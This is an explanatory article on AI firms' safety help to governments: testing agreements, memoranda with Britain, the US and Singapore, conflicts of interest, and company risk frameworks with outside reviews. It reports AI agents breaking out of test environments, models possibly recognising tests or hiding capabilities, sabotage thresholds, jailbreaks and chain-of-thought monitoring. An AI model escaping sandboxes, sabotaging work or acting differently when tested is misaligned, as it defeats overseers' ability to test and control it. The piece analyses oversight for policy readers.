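# What technology firms offer governments on AI safety and risk governance, and what it costs

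## Why do governments ask AI firms for help with safety?

A health ministry may have to decide whether an AI system is safe enough to answer patients' questions. The people who know most about how the system behaves and fails work for the company that wants to sell it.

Governments increasingly turn to AI developers for help with safety, mostly to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and a few others that make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. These firms give public bodies early access to models, explain how they run their own safety tests, train officials, and sometimes supply products free or at a discount. The recipient is often a foreign government. Whether a government gains depends on how good the knowledge is and what it gives up in return, which may be money, independence or some control over its own rules.

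### Some terms

*Safety assurance* is the evidence and argument offered to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and the work of producing and checking them. A chatbot that is safe enough for drafting letters may be dangerous as a source of advice on drug doses. Assurance sometimes takes the form of a safety case. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. A safety case for the ministry's system might claim that it passes every likely emergency to a nurse, and cite trials in which it did so, which someone would then have to check.

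A *risk-governance framework* is an organisation's written rules for identifying risks, deciding which are acceptable, assigning responsibility and acting when a system crosses a limit. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), for instance, sets capability thresholds in five areas, including offensive cyber operations and loss of control, and has rules on deployment decisions and oversight. A ministry could quickly copy a document like this, but showing that a particular model stays below the thresholds is much harder.

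*Technical assistance* means expertise, training, staff or tools that a government receives to help it do its own work, as distinct from goods it buys. In October 2026, Anthropic promised Singapore's digital ministry technical exchanges on evaluating its models and cooperation on capability building (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). The promise is in a *memorandum of understanding* (MOU), a signed statement of shared intentions that usually has no legal force, so a government normally couldn't sue if its partner failed to take part in the exchanges.

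Within government, AI safety work often falls to an *AI safety institute*, a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Some have slightly different names, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Much of their work is *pre-deployment testing*, in which an outside body examines a model before its developer releases it. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with no regulatory powers. An institute without such powers cannot order a developer to fix a dangerous flaw found in testing.

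A *conflict of interest* arises when someone who owes another party sound advice also stands to gain from that party's decision. A company engineer on loan to a ministry would have one, however honest she was, if she helped write the test that her employer's product had to pass. *Regulatory capture* is the steering of public policy away from the public interest towards the interests of the regulated industry. Federal Times' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023) reported that when the White House was brokering the first American safety pledges in July 2023, some experts and smaller competitors feared that costly rules would squeeze out everyone except rich early movers such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Rules that did so without making anyone safer would be a case of capture. Capture is harder to establish than a conflict of interest, which an organisation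 chart can reveal, because one has to know what the policy would have been without the industry's influence.

### What the firms know and governments don't

Governments ask AI firms for help partly because the firms have the models, including some that nobody outside has seen. Bengio and colleagues note that leading developers run internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. A regulator may not know that such a system exists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that a law may cover only developers above some level of computing power or capability, yet give the regulator no authority to demand those figures until it has established that the law applies. Governments can also wait for access after a model is released. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own, had been out for weeks before the agency that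 defends America's critical infrastructure could use it, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank.

The firms also hold records of how people use their products, which matter because test scores are a poor guide to how models behave in use. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment that tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. They also cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, which found unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong benchmark results. A health ministry that saw only the benchmarks would miss both problems, while the company might notice them in its logs.

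Developers also know which safety problems came up while they were building a model and how it performed on their internal tests, and they leave much of this undisclosed. Some of their reasons are legitimate, such as protecting trade secrets and security, but silence can also hide bad practice. Officials who want to know how often AI causes harm therefore have to rely on weaker evidence, such as press coverage of incidents. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) treats this coverage as a useful early warning but an incomplete measure of harm, and cautions public bodies against dismissing a danger merely because the data are incomplete.

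Governments also ask firms for help because of the cost. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing at their recent rate. No ministry is going to repeat that work to check it. The US government's testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

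Testing a model costs far less than training one, and most of the cost is people. IFP estimated that the US centre would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's own AI plan, with computing power costing only 8% as much as staff and overheads. Hiring is the hard part. IFP assumed a typical technical salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, and expected senior researchers to cost more than the scale allows. Politics has not helped. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts that in April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job.

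Some of the gap is therefore a matter of choice. Transformer puts British funding at almost six times the US figure and staff at more than three times, counting a temporary loan as part of the American budget. This difference seems to affect results. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their mid-2026 models each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American one. The documents include only what the companies chose to credit, so they are an imperfect measure, but they suggest that a government can buy real competence for less than the price of a training run.

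Governments also know things that the firms do not. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, a company post from May 2026, says the two institutes and their partner agencies have national security expertise that no company has. A developer can't easily judge how much its model would help a weapons programme without asking people who study weapons programmes, and much of what those people know is secret. Neither firms nor governments can answer some other questions. Bengio and colleagues point out that researchers often cannot trace why a model gave a particular answer, and cannot yet give firm numerical guarantees that it will avoid a given kind of harm.

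### The case for borrowing, and the worry about it

Microsoft's policy paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) makes the case for accepting the help. The company released it while urging Congress to pass a safety law in the first half of 2027. The paper argues that nobody can decide sensibly what to permit without reliable testing. It proposes that developers evaluate their own models, qualified outsiders assess them, and governments test for the gravest risks, with more outside scrutiny as the danger rises. For the most advanced models, the government's test would be compulsory and take place before release. All this requires standards, experts and secure facilities, but the paper says governments "need not build this capacity from scratch". They can start from the practices that industry and others have already developed, and bring in that expertise from the beginning, "while retaining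 authority over requirements, oversight, and consequential decisions".

Governments have good reasons to accept this help. The best models improve from month to month, while major legislation takes years, so a government that insisted on developing its own methods first would be testing last year's systems. CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026) reports that Singapore's regulator and Microsoft gave a similar reason for their June 2026 agreement: AI is moving faster than any single organisation can manage alone. Cooperation has also given governments access to models. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US centre, records that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers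 had often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could examine the underlying models. Without the companies' consent, the testers would have had no legal route to most of this. Refusing help would leave the health ministry less informed without making it more independent.

The worry is that the supplier of the knowledge has a stake in how the government uses it. Microsoft sells AI systems and the cloud computing that runs them, and it would have to follow the rules it recommends. That doesn't make its recommendations wrong, and several would burden the company, especially compulsory testing. *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's president, Brad Smith, even suggested that by 2029 or 2030 some computing power might belong in a national laboratory rather than at Microsoft. Smith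 would also limit government testing to the "true frontier" and exempt models whose weights anyone can download, to spare smaller developers rules they can't meet. These limits address the fear in 2023 that regulation would crush small competitors. But whoever defines the frontier decides which companies face testing, and the people best equipped to define it work for those companies.

OpenAI's motives are similarly unclear. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the company published its own blueprint for federal AI law on 2 June 2026, the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders. It has also pressed policymakers to give the US testing centre more money. OpenAI may want a competent examiner for the public's sake, or it may prefer one federal examiner to many stricter ones, and its conduct so far is consistent with either motive.

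The weak joint in Microsoft's argument, I think most officials would find, is the phrase about retaining authority over requirements.

To set a requirement, officials have to decide what a test must measure and what result is good enough. If the company being tested taught them what can be measured, it has shaped the requirement before anyone exercises authority over it. Microsoft also tells governments to invest in their own science, staff and institutions. A government that did so could borrow industry's methods and still notice where they fall short. A government that only borrowed them would keep the authority to refuse but would not know when to use it. Araujo and colleagues recorded a milder form of this concern in 2024, when critics of the first AI safety institutes called their closeness to industry productive but a possible threat to their impartiality.

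### From pledges to agreements

The current arrangements grew out of voluntary promises. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had committed to security testing, partly by independent experts, and to reporting flaws in their systems. The commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

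Britain was meanwhile assembling people who could do some of the checking. It announced a taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into a safety institute that November, the same month the United States announced its own. Japan followed in February 2024. At a summit in Seoul that May, Microsoft and fifteen other developers signed further commitments and agreed to share more detail with governments than with the public, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*.

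The first formal US testing agreements came on 29 August 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding under which the US AI Safety Institute would get access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to send the firms suggestions for improving safety.

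In June 2025 the Trump administration remade the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". The new name dropped the word "safety", but the testing continued. The centre renegotiated its older agreements to fit the administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Microsoft also reached an agreement with Britain's institute.

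Other governments also signed agreements, some of which went beyond testing. Singapore's MOU with Microsoft of 12 June 2026 also covers the exchange of best practices and governance frameworks (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). In November, Canada joined other countries and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere in an international declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

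In Washington, the work expanded while the public could see less of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that a June 2026 executive order invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to models that cross a classified threshold of cyber capability. Transformer reports that the administration stopped the US centre from publishing its assessments the same month. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September, President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under another voluntary pact, without saying how his administration would monitor it.

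American officials had also asked developers not to share unreleased models with Britain's institute. They reversed that decision by October 2026, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

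## What do firms promise governments, and in what form?

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) with Google's AI laboratory in December 2025. The agreement is shorter than most newspaper features, but it covers automated laboratories, data for fusion research, cyber defence, a version of Google's Gemini model for English schools, and access for the government's own model testers.

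These items serve different purposes. Access for testers helps the government examine Google's own models. Information on the pace of AI progress helps it govern AI in general. The school version of Gemini helps it use Google's products. A rough way to tell an item's purpose is to ask what would remain useful if the government dropped the supplier. Officials who had learned to evaluate models would keep the skill. Test results would still matter for as long as people in the country used the model. An assistant that the firm had built around its own model might be of very little use.

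### How each kind of help works

The simplest form of help is a briefing, in which company staff tell officials what a new model can do, where it fails and what they expect from the next one. Google DeepMind agreed to share "indicators of accelerating AI progress" with Britain, along with information on economic effects and emerging security risks. Anthropic offers governments data from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use its Claude models. A labour ministry could use the data to see which jobs are changing, though only among Anthropic's customers.

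Warnings about accidents are more urgent than other briefings. In autumn 2026, after several AI agents had broken out of their test environments, a senior minister in Singapore called on the leading laboratories to report cyber incidents promptly. *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore* (Young and Yeo, 2026) quotes Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for Asia-Pacific, as replying that the company would share information "as quickly as we responsibly can" once it had identified an incident of concern. Under this promise, Anthropic decides which incidents are of concern and how quickly it can responsibly share information about them.

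Early access lets officials check a briefing for themselves. The developer gives an institute's testers access to a model, sometimes before release, and they try to get it to do dangerous tasks. How much they learn depends on what else the developer provides. If a tester asks the public chatbot how to attack a power station and it refuses, she can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard blocked the answer. She could find out by testing a version without safeguards. To judge how easily an attacker could get round the safeguards, she also needs to know how they work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) credited OpenAI and Anthropic with supplying such details for its evaluations, along with tools they had not made public.

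Much of Microsoft's May 2026 agreement with the United States is joint research, in which the firm and the government develop methods together. Microsoft and NIST, the US standards agency, plan to improve adversarial assessments, in which testers look for misuse and unexpected failures. Microsoft compares this to stress-testing a car's airbags and brakes. The two sides want procedures that other people can repeat, with shared datasets and workflows. The government gains methods that, if they are good, it can also use on later models, and Microsoft gets to help design tests that will be used on its own models.

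Firms can also pay for research. According to the UK government, OpenAI, Microsoft and public bodies from Canada and Australia now back AISI's Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems behave as their makers intend. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that £27 million is available for some 60 projects, along with computing power and mentoring from AISI's scientists. None of this depends on any company's products, but it does mean that companies whose models AISI examines are contributing to one of its programmes.

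Advice on testing standards helps governments govern AI in general. A standard sets what evaluators measure and how they report it, so that two laboratories examining the same model can compare results. Advice on incident response covers who contacts whom, and who can shut down which systems, when a model does damage. Singapore is discussing both with Anthropic. Singapore's June 2026 memorandum with Microsoft includes a more political item, a "policy framework for trusted access to frontier AI models", which TechNode Global lists alongside joint research and information sharing. The framework would presumably set out who may use the most powerful models, and on what conditions. Microsoft sells access to models, so it has more at stake in the framework than in the choice of a benchmark.

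Training can serve any of these purposes, depending on what it teaches. In October 2026 Anthropic held a session with Singapore's AI Safety Institute to teach officials and people from civil society how to evaluate models and assess their risks, skills they could use on any company's model. Britain's memorandum with OpenAI mentions "tailored AI skills workshops" under the heading of adoption, so those would more likely teach people to use AI tools.

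Firms often provide tools as API credits, which are prepaid use of a company's models through its programming interface. The credits let an institution experiment without buying anything, but they work only with that company's models. Firms that offer staff time usually offer engineers. Google DeepMind "may offer engineering expertise" to British departments and to the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI tools. Engineers on loan share a lot of knowledge as they work, and they know their employer's tools best.

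### Britain's agreements

Britain's agreement with Google DeepMind is firmest on access. British scientists "will receive priority access" to the company's scientific models, such as AlphaGenome, and AISI gets "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The clauses on products are looser. The parties will "explore" the Gemini for Government offer, and the company will "seek to develop" the version for schools.

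However, the parties did not define "priority" or specify which models it covers, how long before release testers will see them, whether the safeguards will be off, or whether AISI may publish its findings. Google DeepMind could arguably meet its commitment by giving testers a finished model the day before launch.

Google DeepMind described the partnership rather differently. Its post *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), published the same day as DSIT's text, refers to a new memorandum "focused on foundational security and safety research". In DSIT's text, security is the last of three subjects, after public services and science. Either Isaac and Larter meant a separate document or they were describing only the part that concerned them.

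The research commitments go further than DSIT's text. Google DeepMind offers AISI its proprietary data and ideas as well as its models, and promises joint publications. Researchers will look for ways to monitor a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces on the way to an answer, and will study models that follow instructions correctly but still harm the user's wellbeing. In an economic project, they will simulate real work tasks, have experts score and validate them, and sort them by features such as complexity, hoping to predict long-term effects on the labour market. Most of this work concerns AI in general. Testing of Google DeepMind's own models dates back to AISI's foundation in November 2023, so that part of the agreement continues an existing practice.

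The agreement runs for 36 months and is not legally binding. It creates no financial commitments, so each side presumably pays its own people. Under its terms, taking part "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google DeepMind in competitions for government contracts, and neither side intends to do anything that could create an organisational conflict of interest in later purchases. That neutrality may be hard to maintain, because engineers who spend months inside a department learn what it needs and their competitors don't, even if the people running the tender are fair.

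Britain's earlier memoranda were vaguer. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) are also explicitly not legally binding, but they deal with procurement in one sentence, set no end date and do not cover conflicts of interest. OpenAI committed itself to very little, since the workshops, the safety research and a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI are all qualified by "may". The OpenAI memorandum also covers the company's possible part in AI Growth Zones, the government's sites for new computing infrastructure.

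The Anthropic memorandum combined all these purposes in one agreement. It provided for continued research with AISI on AI risks, and for usage data to inform economic policy. It also included exploring how AI could improve citizens' access to government services. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for job seekers. Anthropic calls this one of the first major outcomes of the collaboration. Its engineers are to work alongside civil servants throughout so that the government can maintain the system independently.

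That is a better aim than most suppliers set themselves, and Anthropic also names building safety expertise inside government as a central goal. But the assistant runs on Claude, so even if civil servants learned to maintain all the code around the model, they would still need Anthropic for the model itself. AISI is part of DSIT, so the same department now tests Claude and builds a public service on it.

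Microsoft's agreement with AISI, from May 2026, is narrower. The partners will study how to evaluate high-risk capabilities, how well safeguards work, and how chatbots interact with users in sensitive contexts, which might include someone in distress asking for advice. AISI announced the agreement in *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, a notice of a few sentences that refers readers to Microsoft's website for more. Neither announcement gives the terms, so outsiders can't tell who pays or what AISI may publish. Microsoft says it will apply the lessons directly to how it designs, tests and deploys its systems, which it hopes will lead to "safer, more secure products for our customers".

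### The American testing agreements

The agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made with the US government in May 2026 are mostly about testing. The Commerce Department's testing centre, part of NIST, examines the firms' models before and after release. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they report back through the centre's taskforce of national security experts. Some of the work can take place in classified settings. NIST's announcement does not cover government use of the firms' products.

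NIST gives several purposes for the agreements, including information sharing, "voluntary product improvements" and a clear view of "the state of international AI competition". The last has little to do with safety, but it helps explain why the administration kept the testing even though it removed "safety" from the centre's name. The centre is also the firms' main point of contact with the federal government on testing, so they do not have to deal with a dozen agencies separately.

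Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) describes the agreements as building on earlier voluntary ones. The executive order likewise only requests early access, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, so a company could decline.

Since the firms signed these agreements, the centre they signed with has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. If a developer agreed in May to show unreleased models to a technical agency, political staff may now hear about the results too.

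### Singapore's agreement with Anthropic

Singapore's memorandum with Anthropic openly combines safety work with other aims. It was signed on 14 October 2026, the day the company opened an office there. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) lists technical exchanges with Singapore's safety institutions on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response, as well as help with skills and Economic Index data. Telecompaper's *Anthropic opens Singapore office and agrees AI cooperation with govt* adds support for small firms. The memorandum also covers the use of AI in the public sector. These details come from public statements about the agreement, whereas the Australian Government (2026) published the text of its own memorandum with Anthropic.

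Singapore got less access than Britain. Sellitto confirmed that Singapore will not see Anthropic's frontier models before their commercial release, though the memorandum covers testing. At the signing, Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann argued for the agreement by saying that when the company trains a new model, "nobody really knows what exactly the capabilities are", and that safety institutes help to find out. The lack of early access somewhat weakens that argument, because Singapore's institute can start testing a model only when the public can use it too. Anthropic has early-access arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, and says these have helped governments form an independent view of where the technology is heading.

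In return, Singapore can offer help with testing models in several languages. Since 2023 its institutions have worked with Anthropic on red-teaming, the deliberate search for a model's weaknesses, in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. A company in San Francisco would struggle to do this well alone, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Tamil.

Singapore is learning to evaluate Claude while also being Anthropic's customer and, through its sovereign wealth fund, a part-owner. More than 1,500 officers of the government's technology agency use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the company wants to help build AI skills among public officers. Koh adds that the fund, GIC, led a $30 billion investment round in Anthropic in February 2026. If evaluators found a serious problem with the model, both Singapore and Anthropic would lose money.

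Legal powers do not guarantee a government access to AI models. Constantin points out that the European Union has such powers. Its AI Office can demand documentation and request access to frontier models, but it has struggled to get access, including to Anthropic's Mythos. Singapore's voluntary arrangement may therefore deliver more than a legal right would, as long as Anthropic wants to cooperate.

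### OpenAI's $5 million for oversight bodies

In August 2026 OpenAI offered $5 million in training, technical support and OpenAI credits over the following year to democratic institutions that oversee governments' use of AI for national security (*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026). The company named no recipients or countries, but a parliament's intelligence committee or an inspector general would seem to qualify.

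OpenAI's reasoning starts from the speed of AI systems, which may act on outdated context or a badly set objective and repeat the mistake many times before anyone notices. Small teams with "paper-era methods" have little hope of keeping up. For example, if an intelligence agency uses a model to choose which intercepted messages its analysts read first, and someone has loaded an obsolete list of suspects, a committee that reviews fifty files a year may never find the error.

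Three principles are meant to guide the work. AI should strengthen human judgement without replacing it, so agencies and overseers still decide whether conduct was lawful. Authorised reviewers should be able to trace how AI contributed to a decision, with protection for classified and private information. Overseers should also use AI, because in OpenAI's view manual oversight cannot scale. The company says it does not oversee governments and should not.

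OpenAI will first work with officials to find places where its tools or advice could help. It will then pilot tools for examining the records of an AI-assisted decision, including the model's inputs and outputs and the other tools it used. In the case of the intercepted messages, a reviewer could see the obsolete list, the ranking the model produced from it and the databases the model searched. OpenAI also plans to consult civil society groups and technical experts as it develops the tools.

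The participating institutions, not OpenAI, will keep control of the evidence, outputs and findings, and only authorised government officials will be able to see them. This rule is sensible for secret material and should also stop the company from suppressing an embarrassing result. Much will depend on details OpenAI has yet to settle in public, such as whether the tools run on the overseer's computers or OpenAI's, and what usage records the company keeps.

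OpenAI says it will judge the initiative by whether authorised reviewers "are better able to fulfill their obligations" and whether citizens have more reason to believe that governments use their AI systems for the intended purposes. It would be hard to show that the company had missed these aims, because it gave no baseline, measure or deadline and appointed no outside judge. Reviewers could supply a measure, for instance by counting the AI-assisted decisions they examined and the errors they caught before and after the initiative. Public trust would be harder to assess, since the findings that might justify it will stay with officials.

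OpenAI's offer is partly help with governing AI and partly help with using its own products. Training reviewers to trace a decision helps with governing AI in general, as do tools that work with any company's model. But OpenAI promises such tools only "where feasible", and the credits pay for its own models. OpenAI also supplies AI for national security work, so an overseer could use one OpenAI system to check an agency's use of another. If the two models share a blind spot, the check will miss errors that the original system missed.

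The $5 million is a modest sum, enough to employ about 25 people for a year at the $195,200 salary that the Institute for Progress assumed for technical staff in the US government. In May 2026, OpenAI committed more than S$300 million (roughly US$235 million) to a programme with Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) to develop and spread applications of AI. That is about 47 times as much, although it includes a laboratory of OpenAI's own.

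### What governments have received so far

The table compares the main agreements. "Testing" means help testing the firm's own models, "governing" means help governing AI in general, and "products" means help using what the firm sells.

| Agreement | Help with | Binding? | What is public | Who pays | What the firm gets | Delivery reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Testing, governing, products | No | Full text, from DSIT | No financial commitments | Research partners; a chance to offer Gemini to departments | Model testing, which began in 2023 |
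| UK and Microsoft, May 2026 | Testing, governing | Not stated | Short announcements by AISI and Microsoft | Not stated | Methods for use in its own products | Plans only |
| US and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Testing, some governing | Voluntary to join; legal force not stated | Press release from NIST | Not stated | Expert testing; a main federal contact | More than 40 evaluations by the date of the announcement |
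| Singapore and Anthropic, October 2026 | Testing, governing, products | Probably not, as a memorandum | Statements by both sides, in Koh and elsewhere | No sum announced | Local testing expertise; closer work with public agencies | One training session |
| OpenAI's offer to oversight bodies, August 2026 | Governing, products | A public pledge | Announcement by OpenAI | OpenAI, partly in its own credits | Not stated; possibly new users | Plans for the following year |

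NIST published the American figure of 40 evaluations on the day it announced the new agreements, so it mostly counts tests done under earlier agreements. It doesn't show what the testers found or what the developers changed.

There is evidence that some earlier work led to changes. NIST (2025) reports that the American and British institutes, working together, found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that the companies made concrete improvements as a result. Both institutes referred readers to posts on the companies' own websites for details, so the public learned of the findings largely from the firms that had been tested. Britain's institute, AISI, publishes some results itself, including an evaluation of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it ranked among the strongest models it had tested. Rights to publish are still in dispute. Constantin cites an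 October 2026 Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought control over what outside reviewers could release.

There is less evidence on training. Anthropic did hold its session in Singapore, and for most of the other promises there is so far not even that much evidence of delivery. But attendance doesn't establish whether the participants can now evaluate a model without Anthropic's help, which their government would need to know.

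In the newest American promise, announced by the White House in December 2026, AI companies will hire outside auditors to monitor the safety of their models. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the deadline as 31 December and reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The deadline makes it easy to check whether the firms have hired auditors, although the auditors will be hired by the firms they examine.

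## How good is the safety experience that firms pass on?

A firm that trains officials or advises them on standards mostly teaches its own way of working. Anthropic and OpenAI have documented much of how they work, and in 2026 both also published a good deal about what went wrong.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic's (2026) policy page, updated on 2 December, still lists it as current. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how it meets new Californian and European rules, but it still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

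### How a leading firm does it

Both frameworks begin with *capability thresholds*, which are abilities that would call for stronger precautions if a model gained them. Anthropic has four. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make known weapons, and the other covers models that could replace the world-leading specialists needed to design new ones. The third threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on so heavily, and give so much access, that the systems could plausibly commit sabotage and raise the odds of a later catastrophe. The fourth would be crossed if Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical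 capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with a "high" and a "critical" level for each.

Fixing a threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to dismiss a worrying result after seeing it, but the company can still rewrite the threshold. Anthropic overhauled its policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July, at least once to change the threshold for new weapons.

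Evaluators then test the model, trying to get the best performance they can out of it, because weak testing can make a dangerous model look harmless. This is easy to get wrong. Looking back on the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Even good tests may not settle whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model. It told the public the next day, without waiting to be certain, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

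More capable models need stronger safeguards, and in 2024 Anthropic set out a plan for these with four layers. First, staff vet customers who want special access. Second, *classifiers*, AI models that screen questions and answers, block dangerous exchanges as they happen. Third, slower, more thorough screening follows. Fourth, when someone finds a *jailbreak*, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards, engineers try to patch it quickly. The company also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks.

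Anthropic then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, in a report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes eight claims about *misalignment*, an AI system's pursuit of aims or methods that its makers did not intend. Two of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic also lists ways in which it could be wrong, for example that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This layout lets a critic dispute a single claim and see which other parts of the argument depend on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to do about the models. The board hears afterwards, and has to approve the report itself only when the case for going ahead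 relies heavily on the risks that other developers pose anyway.

After release, staff and automated monitors look for misuse and strange behaviour among customers and inside the company. When something goes wrong, reviewers try to find out what happened, whether it happened elsewhere, and what to change.

### What outsiders make of it

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published the closest outside examination of Anthropic's practice. In October 2026, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards or the training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"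 and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

That finding is awkward for a government that hopes to copy the practice, because a company can't teach a ministry how to have models that are too weak to do much damage. The ministry could copy other parts, such as the monitoring, but those impressed METR less. The reassurance that comes from weak models will also fade as models improve.

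The review by Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They described their effort as "relatively lightweight" and had agreed that Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions and has since promised evaluators more access.

METR got much more access, including to a good deal of unpublished data, for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the most informative evidence to avoid helping competitors. Officials who read the public version therefore have to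 trust METR for much of the argument. That is still better than trusting Anthropic, particularly as METR (2026) had found in May that the company's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject.

Critics also complain that the promises have become weaker. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay if it clearly leads the field with a highly capable model. Nathan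 Calvin, a critic of the company, complained about the change, among other things, in October. Chief executive Dario Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Whoever is right about the company, a health ministry does not face the same competition. If it delays a patient helpline for a year, no rival ministry will release a worse one, although some patients will ask a public chatbot in the meantime. A government that used version 3.4 as a template would be copying a compromise that Anthropic made because of its competitors. Lawmakers do use these documents as templates, and GovAI counts California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the laws that build on company frameworks.

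OpenAI's framework has also had a mixed reception. The company's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the clearer structure and the new attention to misalignment inside the company, but objects that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance. Without one, a company can say it has a safeguard without saying whether it stops 90% of attempts or 99.9%.

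### The failures of 2026

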